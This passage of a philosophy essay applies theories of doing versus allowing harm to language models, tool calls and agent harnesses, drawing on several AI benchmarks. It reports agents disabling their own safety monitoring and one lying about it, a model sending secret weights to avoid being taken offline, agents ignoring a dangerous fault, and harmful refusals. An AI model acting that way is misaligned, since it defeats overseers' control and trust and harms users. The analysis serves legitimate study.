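Bennett accepts that Henry "allows" the dust to fall, but he doesn't think this wording settles whether Henry's case is a doing or an allowing. In Kick, Agent also "allows" the vehicle to roll on when he kicks the rock away, and Bennett counts that as a clear doing. Bennett still needs to explain why people are so sure that Henry's stillness is an allowing.

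Bennett's explanation is that people assume stillness is an allowing, even when it isn't, because they are used to it being one of many ways to let something happen. Stillness is nearly always on what he calls the "roomy side" of the line, and it takes some effort to construct a situation in which keeping still is almost the only way to bring about something interesting.

This explanation partly carries over to models. Silence is also on the roomy side for most outcomes, including the patient's illness. The explanation also covers the alarm case, because a reply that has a noticeable effect usually has it because of its particular words. But a case like Henry's is much easier to construct for a model. A developer needs only a line of code that checks for empty output, and has good reason to include one, since empty output may mean that something has gone wrong. If people who build such systems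 every day still thought of the model's silence as an allowing, Bennett could hardly explain this by their lack of experience.

Bennett also tries to change our intuitions about Henry. Suppose Henry finds it almost impossible to keep still, but "sweats and strains" to do so because he wants the circuit to close. His success now feels more like making something happen. If he gives up and lets his body shift, that feels more like allowing something not to happen.

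A model has no obvious counterpart to this strain. An empty output takes less computation than any reply, and it would still take no effort if we trained the model to produce one only once in a million calls. A model that reasons for several pages about whether to reply, and then shows the user nothing, looks a little more like the straining Henry, but its output isn't empty, because it includes the reasoning. We may also see the resemblance because of the model's apparent intention to stay silent. Bennett's own example has this problem, since Henry strains *because* he wants the result, and Bennett's test is supposed to ignore what people want.

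Bennett's most persuasive example comes from *The Act Itself*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Agent finds himself sitting on Patient's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he stays still and she suffocates. Most people would probably agree that he kills her, so it seems that a person can do harm by keeping still.

The example less clearly supports Bennett's way of drawing the line. Suppose Agent is heavier, so that fidgeting or waving his arms no longer helps and Patient can breathe only if he gets off her. Most of his possible movements would now lead to her death, so by Bennett's test he merely allows it. Yet he seems to be suffocating her just as before. Perhaps it matters that his weight is crushing her, rather than how many of his movements would save her.

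The closest counterpart for a model might be a telephone line that it occupies. Suppose a hospital connects an urgent caller to a model, and any non-empty output passes the caller to a nurse. The model returns an empty output, the line stays blocked, and the caller dies waiting. The model is in the way, much as Agent is. But it stops computing once it returns the empty output, and the harness then keeps the line blocked, whereas Agent's body keeps pressing down for as long as he sits there.

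Bennett once imagined a critic telling him to admit defeat because hardly anyone agreed with him about Henry. He thought ordinary talk of making and allowing might be unsystematic, might express a clear distinction that he had failed to describe, or might follow a clear distinction imperfectly. He favoured the last explanation, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. The best rival to his test doesn't give stillness a special role either, which helped his case.

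### Donagan's test

That rival comes from Alan Donagan's book *The Theory of Morality*. It relies on a distinction between intervening in events and letting them take their course. A woman's head might move because a brick hits it, because she nods, or because she feels a sneeze coming and decides not to suppress it. When the brick hits her, she doesn't exercise her agency. When she nods, she intervenes in what Donagan calls the course of nature, which Bennett interprets as what would have happened if she had not exercised her agency. When she lets herself sneeze, she exercises her agency but abstains from intervening, because her head moves exactly as it would have anyway.

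Bennett had to repair Donagan's account before comparing it with his own, because Donagan sometimes seems to imply that a person allows something only if they abstain from intervening at the time. In Stayback, Agent may well be making a daisy chain, which is an intervention, but he still allows the vehicle to be destroyed. In Bennett's repaired version, a person allows an outcome if they could have prevented it and it would also have happened if they had not exercised their agency at all. If it would not have happened without their exercise of agency, it is a doing.

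Both tests can use the same square. Bennett compares the areas on the two sides of the line. Donagan's test depends only on which side contains the point representing how the person would have moved without exercising their agency. It can therefore give a verdict even when the line divides the square in half.

The tests usually agree because that point is usually in the larger region. Bennett separates them with itches and muscle spasms, which can make the body move in a specific way without the person exercising agency.

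| Case | Bennett's test | Donagan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Dust: Henry sits still and is perfectly comfortable | Doing | Allowing |
| Dust: Henry sits still despite a terrible itch that would have made him move | Doing | Doing |
| Detector: Henry waves an arm | Allowing | Doing |
| Stayback: Agent suppresses a spasm that would have shoved the rock into the vehicle's path | Allowing | Doing |
| Push: Agent could suppress a spasm but lets it push the vehicle | Doing | Allowing |

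The example of Henry straining against an itch is persuasive because both tests count his stillness as a doing, but they disagree when he is comfortable.

Donagan's test has its own counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from *The Act Itself*. An alarm will sound if Henry presses a button, and a spasm is about to jerk his hand into it, but he suppresses the spasm. Donagan's test counts the alarm's silence as something Henry does, but it seems more natural to say that he merely refrained from setting off the alarm.

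Bennett concludes that he and Donagan are both right. When people talk about making and allowing, they may have either idea in mind, or both, and they are confident that something is an allowing only when it fits both. He suspects that few people would comfortably say that Agent merely allowed the vehicle to be destroyed when he let a spasm push it. According to the encyclopedia, Bennett thinks that when the two tests give different results, people become uncertain and fall back on the rule of thumb that moving is doing and keeping still is allowing.

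This would explain the usual intuitions about Quinn's cases, where the two tests disagree. A simpler explanation is that people agree with Donagan, whose verdicts match intuition in both cases if Henry is comfortable in the dust case. Bennett therefore needs the spasm examples to show that people don't always side with Donagan, and intuitions about those examples are less steady.

### What if a model did not exercise its agency?

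To apply Donagan's test to a model, we need to know what would have happened if the model had not exercised its agency, assuming it has any. There are at least three possibilities: nobody would have called it, it would have returned an empty output, or the software would have ignored its scores and drawn every token at random.

We can leave out the possibility that the request went to another model, because that would replace one model's agency with another's. Donagan excluded everyone's agency from the course of nature, not just that of the person whose conduct we are judging.

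| What would have happened instead | Watchdog: the model is silent | Alarm: the model writes "Good morning" | Empty reply: the patient falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody calls the model | Depends on the watchdog | Doing | Allowing |
| The model returns an empty output | Allowing | Doing | Allowing |
| The software draws tokens at random | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| *Bennett's test, for comparison* | *Doing* | *Allowing* | *Allowing* |

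If nobody had called the model, the result in the watchdog case would depend on whether the watchdog acts when no reply arrives. A watchdog that only checks replies would have left the ventilation on, so the miner's death would be a doing. One that also acts when no reply arrives within the hour would have cut the power, so the death would be an allowing.

Bennett's objection to a similar proposal is a better reason to reject this option. Some philosophers have suggested that a person allows something if it would have happened even in their absence. Bennett objects that removing the person can change the whole situation. In Stayback, for example, a fool might have started the vehicle rolling only because he saw Agent standing there. Likewise, without a model, the mine's operators might have asked an engineer to write the report, and the patient might have rung a friend. We want to know what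 would have happened if the model had received the same question but had not exercised its agency.

An empty output fits this description better, and it gives the intuitive verdict in all three cases. But it makes the test trivial for silence, because whatever happens when a model is silent would have happened if it had been silent. Silence could never count as a doing, however we set up the watchdog. The slogan about doing nothing would become true by definition, when the watchdog case was supposed to help us decide whether it is true.

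Donagan's test isn't trivial in this way for people. He held that the body and mind of a person who lost all power of action would go on changing according to the laws of nature. A sleeping person can still twitch or scratch, which is why Henry's stillness is a doing when he resists an itch. But the empty output is one of the model's possible outputs, and the software draws its end token in the same way as any other token. Choosing the empty output as the point where agency stops is a little like Bentham's mistake of treating rest as negative in itself.

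Random tokens avoid this problem because they remove the model's contribution and leave the rest of the process running. But when the line divides the output space as unevenly as it does in the table, a random output is very likely to fall in the larger region. Donagan's test then gives the same verdicts as Bennett's, so it can't independently support them. It is also doubtful that gibberish is the course of nature for a model, since the harness was built to run on the model's scores.

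Donagan's test can agree or disagree with Bennett's in the watchdog and alarm cases, depending on a choice that Donagan's account doesn't settle. If Bennett is right that people judge confidently only when both tests agree, we should expect them to be unsure about these cases once they think about them. The patient's illness, by contrast, counts as an allowing under Bennett's test and all three versions of Donagan's, provided the patient would not have found help elsewhere.

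### What do omission-bias benchmarks measure?

Research on omission bias in language models relies on an idea much like Donagan's. In the OMIT benchmark, Lee and colleagues define inaction as not acting to change the "default trajectory", meaning what would otherwise happen. In one version of the dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer down by default, and in the other the friend will not. A model shows omission bias if it answers "no" both times, leaving the default in place.

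Of the eight models, Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, 0.063, and Gemma-3-12B had the highest, 0.550. But Gemini-2.0-Flash also had the highest rate of the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both versions of 22.7% of the dilemmas, so its low score doesn't mean it was unaffected by the framing. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had omission-bias rates between 0.060 and 0.252.

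Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed, so these figures don't show how common the bias is in general. The eight main models averaged about 0.30 on the selected dilemmas but only about 0.17 on a random sample from the full pool. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average on the selected dilemmas to 0.14, while asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised it to 0.57.

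Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had already used paired questions of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Lee and colleagues report that Cheung et al. used only 13 pairs and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

Bennett's test usually gives the same classifications when applied to the person in the dilemma. Most of the ways that person could move would tell the friend neither to go ahead nor to stop, so whatever follows by default is an allowing. For the model's own answer, however, Lee and colleagues instructed the models to write exactly "yes" or "no" and not to abstain. If those are the only two possible outputs, each makes up half of the output space and the test gives no verdict on either. "No" recommends inaction, but it takes no less effort to write than "yes".

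Both benchmarks therefore measure which choices models recommend to other agents, not whether a model's own silence is a doing or an allowing. OMIT's results would also have left out any pair with an empty reply, because Lee and colleagues calculated their rates only from pairs in which they could read both answers. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, that left 207 of the 218 pairs.

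## How do tool calls and missed interventions sort?

Bennett's test is easier to apply to tool calls than to other outputs, because a fixed rule in a program determines which outputs have an effect. For the poisonous gas recipe, we had to guess how many wordings the user could follow.

Suppose a call that deletes a company's database takes 20 tokens. We can allow for a thousand versions of it, with different spacing, for example, or with other functions that have the same effect. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the cap is 1,000, the call could begin at any of 981 positions, so the share of outputs that delete the database is at most about

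$$s \le \frac{981 \times 10^3}{(10^5)^{20}} \approx 10^{-94}$$

Raising the cap to 128,000 tokens increases this only to about 10<sup>-92</sup>. The verdict on the floodgate changed with the cap because a single word could open the gate. A call of only five tokens with one permitted version is long enough to avoid this problem, since even at the higher cap it appears in only about one output in 10<sup>20</sup>. So an outcome depends on a positive fact if it needs a particular call, and on a negative fact if only a particular call would have prevented it.

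### Four cases

In the database case, a user asks a model to free up disk space, and the model calls a function that deletes the company's customer records.

In the valve case, a model monitors a chemical plant where the pressure in a pipe is rising. It could call a function that closes a valve, but it writes a summary of the readings instead. Nobody sees the summary until the pipe has burst.

In the lifeboat case, a coastguard officer has sent a lifeboat to a sinking yacht. The model managing dispatch calls a function that cancels the order. The lifeboat turns back and the yacht's crew drown.

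In the waiting case, a fault is spreading through a power grid. The model could isolate the faulty line, but instead it calls a function named "wait" with a duration of ten minutes, and a town loses its electricity.

The table assumes that the decisive call in each case is as long as the deletion call and has as many versions.

| Case | Relevant fact about the model | Share of outputs that make it true | Verdict |
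|---|---|---:|---|
| Database | It made a call that deletes the records | 10<sup>-94</sup> | Doing |
| Valve | It made no call that would close the valve | Nearly 100% | Allowing |
| Lifeboat | It made a call that cancels the rescue | 10<sup>-94</sup> | Doing |
| Waiting | It made no call that would isolate the line | Nearly 100% | Allowing |

The waiting case shows that making a tool call isn't always a doing. Very few possible outputs contain a valid call to "wait", so the fact that the model made one is positive. But the blackout doesn't depend on that call, because the fault would also have spread if the model had written a poem or nothing at all. In the same way, the crash in Stayback doesn't depend on Agent's daisy chain.

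A different harness could reverse this verdict. Suppose a backup system isolates the line if it receives no valid call within a minute, and any valid call resets its timer. Nearly all possible outputs would then have prevented the blackout, because nearly all of them contain no valid call. The model's call to "wait" reset the timer and kept the backup system from isolating the line, so the blackout is a doing.

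The verdict on the valve would be the same if the model had never opened the message reporting the rising pressure. In 1983, Bennett considered limiting negative relevance to people who knew they could make a difference, but objected that this would rule out by definition the excuse "He was negatively relevant, but he didn't know". He accepted that this excuse is available far more often for negative relevance than for positive. The verdict does depend on the model's tools. If the harness offered no way to close the valve or alert anyone, no possible output would have prevented the burst, and the model's conduct would have no relevance to it.

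### Removing a safeguard

The lifeboat case has the same structure as Kick. The sea already threatens the crew, a rescue is on its way, and the model stops it. Bennett counts this as a doing because the deaths depend on a specific tool call.

Philippa Foot would disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she distinguishes four ways to be involved in a harmful sequence. A person can start it, keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it (which she calls "enabling"), or fail to stop it. She counts the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it. Cancelling the lifeboat removes a barrier, so on her account the model allows the crew to drown.

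Jeff McMahan holds that someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm only if they also provided the barrier, and only if it either needs more from them to keep working or isn't yet in operation. The coastguard officer sent this lifeboat, so cancelling it counts as doing harm on both McMahan's view and Bennett's. If the model had ordered the lifeboat itself and cancelled it before it left the harbour, McMahan would presumably say that the model allowed the deaths. Bennett would still count the cancellation as doing harm, as he did with his imagined phone call to his accountant to stop a gift to a village.

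McMahan also accepts that one person can remove a barrier on behalf of another, or as part of a team. In one of his examples, a firefighter moves a net from under one falling person to catch five others, and it doesn't seem to matter if a second firefighter moves it instead. This makes his view harder to apply to AI agents that work together. If one agent orders a lifeboat and another cancels it, we have to decide whether they are enough of a team for the order to count as the second agent's own. Bennett's test doesn't raise this question, because it depends only on what the second agent could have produced.

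*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which agents weakened internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

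By Bennett's test, the loss of monitoring was a doing in both incidents, whatever the agents took their instructions to mean. Foot could agree, because nothing else was about to end the monitoring. Bennett and Foot would disagree about a later harm that the monitoring would have stopped. If another agent had stolen data while the monitoring was down, Bennett would count weakening the monitoring as doing that harm, while Foot would count it as only enabling the harm.

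### An "omission" that takes a tool call

Researchers who study harmful AI behaviour sometimes draw the line between doing and allowing differently from Bennett. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) sort 18 harms into six categories. One category, "physical omission", contains delaying non-urgent help, withholding urgent help, and cancelling an emergency dispatch, "knowingly leaving one person to die".

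By Bennett's test, cancelling a dispatch is a doing, for the same reason as in the lifeboat case. Foot would count the death as allowed, but even she wouldn't call the cancellation an omission, because she thinks a person can allow harm by acting. Withholding help is usually an allowing. In the study's simulated mailbox, however, a model can commit a harm only by calling one of several action tools, including one that changes a case and has a field for a delay in minutes. If such a call holds back help that was already on its way, the resulting injury is also a doing.

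Jaipersaud and Creager studied how a model chooses when it can keep an assigned goal only by committing a harm. They paired each of the 18 harms with each of 14 goals, which ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. They tested the resulting 252 conflicts on one older model with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

In the simplest version, the model answered with a single letter to choose between the harm and the loss of the goal, and the researchers calculated its preference from its scores for the two letters. They had separately asked it to compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another. More important goals moved its preference towards harm, and more severe harms moved it towards refusal. The sum of these two effects explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting. Accounting for differences between the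 six categories raised this only to 59%, so the "omission" label seems to have mattered little once severity was taken into account. That category mixes doings with allowings, so the result doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to Bennett's distinction.

Jaipersaud and Creager then inserted a letter as the model's answer and asked the model to act by making a tool call. It made the harmful call about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal.

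When the researchers put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, the model's tendency to choose harm depended heavily on the form of its reply. Its average probability of choosing harm was 37.5% when it had to answer with a letter. It chose harm in 47.8% of replies when it described its next step in words, and in 73.8% when it had to make a tool call. In one scenario, it could avoid ten minutes offline by sending secret model weights to an outsider. It gave the letter for harm a probability below 0.1%, but chose to send the weights in all ten written replies and all ten tool calls.

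In the mailbox, by contrast, the harmful choice became less common as the model had to work out more for itself. It ended with the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the instructions named that action, in 25.4% when the model had to infer it from messages already open, and in 2.8% when it also had to find and open the messages. In 84% of the runs in this last group, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, so the low figure doesn't mean that it nearly always refused. If the goal it failed to achieve was to prevent a hundred deaths, and only one particular call would have prevented them, the model allowed the deaths whether or not it refused.

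### Do models refuse less when they have tools?

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with functions that could carry them out. Each model received the same requests under three conditions: in an ordinary chat, with the functions listed but an instruction to answer in prose, and with an instruction to make the call.

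| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Functions listed, prose requested | Call requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

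Every model refused less often when it had tools, and listing the functions accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop. Instructions that encouraged tool use without listing any functions had little effect.

The models seem to have detected that the requests were harmful, because Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests from the models' internal activity. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because another model judged the chat replies, while a program checked for the relevant calls in the tool conditions. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could.

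The probability measure again works poorly for models that comply readily. If Llama-3.1-8B's average compliance rate of about 90% held for a single request to make a harmful tool call, the call would count as an allowing under this measure, but as a doing if we count outputs.

A model can also decline in words and make the harmful call anyway. If it writes "I can't delete this" and then makes a valid deletion call, the harness deletes the file. The relevant fact is that the model made the call, so the loss is a doing.

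### What happens when the harness asks again?

Many harnesses respond to a malformed call by returning an error and letting the model try again, unlike in the cases so far, where such a call had no effect. In Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox, for example, the task stays open after a rejected call, up to a limit of 16 calls.

If a harness keeps asking until it gets a valid call, only valid calls can end the task. Let *a* be the share of single outputs that contain a valid call leading to the outcome, and *b* the share that contain any other valid call. If the harness permits *n* attempts and acts on the first valid call, the share of all possible series of attempts that lead to the outcome is

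$$s_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

With one attempt, this share is *a*. With unlimited attempts, it is *a*/(*a* + *b*), because malformed outputs no longer count. Suppose the model can only delete the database or archive it, and *a* and *b* are both 10<sup>-94</sup>. With 16 attempts, the share that deletes it is about 10<sup>-93</sup>, so the deletion is a doing. With unlimited attempts, the share is 50%, and the test doesn't classify the deletion as either doing or allowing.

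The share would not reach even 1% until about 10<sup>92</sup> attempts, so no realistic limit on attempts makes a difference. Removing the limit does make a difference, although a competent model would produce a valid call within a few attempts with or without a limit.

If we consider only valid calls, the verdict can depend on functions unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the plant's harness doesn't limit attempts, and the model logs a pressure reading instead of closing the valve. The table counts each valid call once.

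| Calls available to the model | Share that leaves the valve open | Verdict on the burst pipe |
|---|---:|---|
| Close the valve; log the reading | 50% | No verdict |
| Close the valve; log the reading; wait for 1 to 3,600 seconds | 99.97% | Allowing |
| Close the valve at any of 3,600 speeds; log the reading | 0.03% | Doing |

The same problem arose with the pesticide form, but here a designer could cause it just by adding a speed setting. Requiring a stable division would remove the strange verdicts, but we would then have no verdict on a clear missed intervention.

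Restricting the format matters less if a call also has to contain an exact identifier. In one of Jaipersaud and Creager's set-ups, software forces every output to be a correctly formed call but doesn't control which tool it names or what it puts in the fields. Each contact's identifier ends in eight characters, each a digit or a letter from "a" to "f". Even if the software required that pattern, there would be 16<sup>8</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible endings. If a call with the wrong identifier has no effect, almost no correctly formed call would send the secret file to the outsider. Sending it is therefore a doing, even though the model can't produce gibberish outside the fields.

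### Approvals and vetoes

A harness also determines what happens if the model does nothing effective. Suppose a hospital uses a model to review requests for access to patient records. Under an approval rule, the harness opens the records only if the model calls "approve". The model approves a request from a stalker, who finds a patient's address and attacks her. Few possible outputs contain a valid approval, so the attack is a doing. (This assumes that no other reviewer would have approved the request. Like the router's second model, a backup reviewer could turn the approval into an allowing.)

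Under a veto rule, the harness opens the records after an hour unless the model calls "veto". The model receives the same request, writes "This looks fine" and makes no call. Nearly all possible outputs would have let the request through, so the model allows the attack. It would also have allowed the attack if it had called "approve" and the harness had ignored the call. If calling "approve" opened the records an hour early, the early access would count as doing, but the attack would still count as allowing if the stalker would have carried it out anyway.

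Frances Kamm's reply to a similar worry suggests that the difference between the approval and veto rules isn't just one of presentation, even though the model makes the same mistake under both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene, except where several causes would each be enough to produce the outcome. Describing a request differently doesn't change that baseline, but replacing an approval rule with a veto rule does, because the software then behaves differently when the model makes no call. Even so, a hospital could turn most of its model's harmful doings into allowings by putting every decision under a veto rule, without making any patient safer.

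### When several agents could have stepped in

Missed interventions also occur when agents work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

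Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Some rationalised the problem, ignored it or passed responsibility to another agent. Across the five models tested, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

The patient records were synthetic, but suppose a hospital had used one of these programs and a patient had died after the program sent them home. All eight coders could edit the shared files. If each could have corrected the program in time, each allowed the death, because nearly all of its possible outputs would have left the fault in place. Sending a message such as "that isn't my module" doesn't change this unless it stops another coder who was about to fix the fault, in which case it counts as doing harm. The coder that wrote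 the faulty part may also have done harm by writing it, if doctors would otherwise have treated the patient.

The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues found was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and give the team a written safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. Bennett's test would classify a safety lead that ignored the fault the same way as any other coder that ignored it, because being put in charge doesn't change which outputs would have fixed the fault.

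## Does it matter morally which side an output falls on?

Bennett argued that doing harm is not in itself worse than allowing the same harm, though most people think it is. He calls this view the neutrality thesis, and his test is part of his argument for it. Suppose someone's behaviour led to a disaster, and we would normally blame him for it. In his 1980 lectures, Bennett holds that the blame can't shrink just because most of the other ways he could have behaved would have led to the same disaster. On Bennett's analysis, that is all it means to say that he allowed the disaster, so the fact that he allowed it can't in itself make him less to blame.

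Language models make Bennett's premise easier to accept. Approving a poisoner's order on the pesticide form could be a doing or an allowing, depending on how many kinds of approval and denial the designer had listed. It would be absurd to blame anyone less for the poisoning because the form listed more ways to approve the order.

Perhaps this shows only that Bennett's test picks out something trivial, and that people have another distinction in mind when they call killing worse than letting die. Bennett argues that his conclusion extends to killing and letting die as well. Letting someone die is at least as bad as being negatively relevant to their death, because it also involves facts that tend to increase blame, such as knowledge of the danger. By the neutrality thesis, negative relevance is no better than positive relevance. And positive relevance, he argues, is no better than killing,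 which differs from it only in that no other agent and no string of coincidences comes between the conduct and the death. Coincidences may make a death harder to predict, but then the unpredictability is the excuse, not the coincidences themselves. He also doubts that anyone would defend the plea "I didn't kill her; I merely hired someone to kill her", which relies on another agent's involvement.

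That last step is less convincing when applied to a model that gives a user a recipe for poisonous gas. The model has not hired anyone, and the user already had the plan. We could agree that hiring a killer is as bad as killing and still think answering a killer's question is less bad than releasing the gas.

### Why doing harm usually looks worse

Bennett accepts that people who do harm usually deserve more blame than people who allow it. He thinks this is because the harm we do is usually easier to avoid, and we more often know about it.

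His test explains the first point the same way it explains why "Don't go to Sri Lanka" is usually easier to obey than "Go to Sri Lanka". The second point is that we could have prevented countless bad things but had no idea that we could.

In 1983, Bennett called this kind of evidence a "signpost". If your neighbours' car is in their driveway, you shouldn't play loud music with the windows open, but only because the car shows that they are at home. Likewise, if someone merely allowed a harm, that suggests it was hard to avoid or that they didn't know about it. Those facts, rather than the allowing itself, may excuse them.

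For language models, the distinction between doing and allowing is a less reliable sign of how easily harm could have been avoided. Harmful completions fit Bennett's explanation, since a model can nearly always refuse, and refusing is easy. But a harmful refusal may be just as easy to avoid. If a model can write detailed guidance for a psychiatrist, as in IatroBench's motivating example, it can write the same guidance for the patient by generating a few hundred more tokens.

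People also have an excuse for not helping that mostly doesn't apply to models. Bennett points out that we can often help any one of a group of people but not all of them, because our time or money would run out. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so answering one patient rarely means turning another away.

If a weak model can't reliably work out a safe dose, its answer may hurt the patient too, and a harmless way to help is hard to find. So how easily a model can avoid a harmful refusal depends on its abilities. As models improve, this excuse for refusing gets weaker, but the refusal's classification under Bennett's test stays the same.

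Knowledge doesn't separate the two sides well either, at least in conversation. Someone who doesn't phone to warn of a house fire usually doesn't know about the fire, but a model that refuses to help a patient has just read a description of the problem. What the model doesn't know tends to affect both what it does and what it allows. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), notes that its assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, how they will use a reply, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An agent that monitors a chemical plant is more like the person who didn't phone, since it may never open the message about the danger.

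Avoiding a harmful completion can also harm users. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model, in the same words, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. One of them wants to poison somebody and would succeed with the answer. The other 999 want to be safe, and two of them will have an equally serious accident without it. If the model can only answer everyone or refuse everyone, answering does one harm and refusing allows two. On the neutrality thesis, it should answer. Refusing is better only if doing a harm counts more than twice as heavily as allowing one. The accidents happen to users, so we can miss them if we ask only how hard refusing is for the model.

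Bennett would probably not excuse the model for the two accidents just because a search engine or another model would have given the same warning. He rejects a similar excuse in a story about ten people who each control one switch in a circuit. All the switches are closed, and when a dynamo starts, the current will cause an atrocity unless somebody opens a switch. Nobody does. Each of the ten could have prevented the atrocity alone, and Bennett thinks the fact that the other nine could have too does not reduce anyone's blame.

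### Could it matter only sometimes?

Philosophers often argue about neutrality with pairs of examples. In one well-known pair, a man poisons his wife out of hatred and greed, and another man, for the same reasons, withholds the antidote after his wife accidentally takes poison. Michael Tooley and others conclude that the two are equally bad. Bennett agrees with the conclusion but distrusts the argument, because a small moral difference would be hard to notice when both men behave so wickedly.

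Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy person to get organs for five patients who will otherwise die. That suggests that doing harm is much worse than allowing it. But Judith Jarvis Thomson compares the surgeon with someone who can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. This is also a choice between killing one person and letting five die, yet most people think diverting the trolley is permissible. Bennett infers that something other than the difference between doing and allowing must explain the strong reaction to the surgeon.

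Bennett's own examples were early versions of Nohelp and Suit, the stories about an African village. He invites readers to vary what he stands to lose and how badly the village needs the money, and expects them to start condemning him at about the same point in both stories. But when he replaced the lawsuit with the call to his accountant, as in Cancel, the moral difference vanished completely. He wrote in 1983 that such "cheap, easy victories" made him wonder whether his distinction was the one people cared about.

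He also took seriously the idea that the distinction matters in some settings but not others. He argued that if so, the distinction can be only part of a reason, because a complete reason counts wherever it applies. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to identify the other part, for which he found two candidates.

One argument that the difference between doing and allowing matters morally appeals to rights. Perhaps we have a right not to be killed but no right to be kept alive. Bennett was willing to grant this, but he denied that it settles how bad it is to fail to save someone. Such a failure might be just as bad as violating a right, even if it violates none.

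The other candidate came from a Linacre Centre working party on euthanasia, which held that difficulty must always count when we judge an omission, but seldom when we judge a positive act. Bennett thought the working party might have confused how often this excuse is true with how much it counts when it is. He also noted that we excuse rail and air transport, which lead to deaths, because doing without them would be so inconvenient. A company that releases a general-purpose model, knowing that a few users will do harm with its answers, could offer the same excuse for harm that Bennett's test classes as positive.

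Bennett concluded that his argument still stood, though he had shown only that the two candidates he could find were unconvincing.

### What belongs to whom

Fiona Woollard has since offered a third candidate. In *The New Trolley Problem*, she summarises her defence of the distinction with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it in time only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob may drive on in the second case but may not push the boulder in the first, although in both cases Victor will die if Bob saves himself, and Bob will die otherwise.

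Woollard draws the line differently from Bennett. On her account, Bob does harm if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects his behaviour to Victor's death; for example, he pushed the boulder, it rolled and it hit Victor. In the second case, Bob's only connection to the death is that his car was not in the way. That is a negative fact about something that belongs to Bob, and she treats it as a mere condition.

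The line between doing and allowing matters, she argues, because nothing could really belong to us without it. Her laptop would not be hers if anyone could use it whenever they liked, or if she had to type up strangers' work whenever that helped them more than it burdened her. For our bodies to belong to us, we likewise need constraints against others harming us and permissions to refuse to serve them, though neither is absolute.

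Bennett can also explain why Bob may drive on, since he thinks people are entitled to give extra weight to their own interests. But he applies this equally to doing and allowing. If saving his own life excuses Bob for leaving Victor in the boulder's path, it should also excuse him for pushing the boulder, other things being equal. Few people will accept that, which gives Woollard's view a clear advantage here.

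### What changes when the agent is a machine?

Woollard thinks the two halves of her defence don't apply equally well when a driverless car replaces Bob. The half that protects victims mostly still applies. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she adapts a case from Frances Kamm. A driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it carries on, it will kill the pedestrian. She thinks the car should have to stop, just as a human driver would, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian whoever or whatever is driving.

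Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses, think machines are too different from people for the distinction between doing and allowing to matter morally. They argue that autonomous machines are not agents because they lack consciousness, and so lack beliefs and desires. On their view, only the results of what such machines do can be good or bad, and it would be best if the machines behaved like perfect consequentialists. But they also think that designing a machine to kill someone is hardly less wrong than killing that person yourself.

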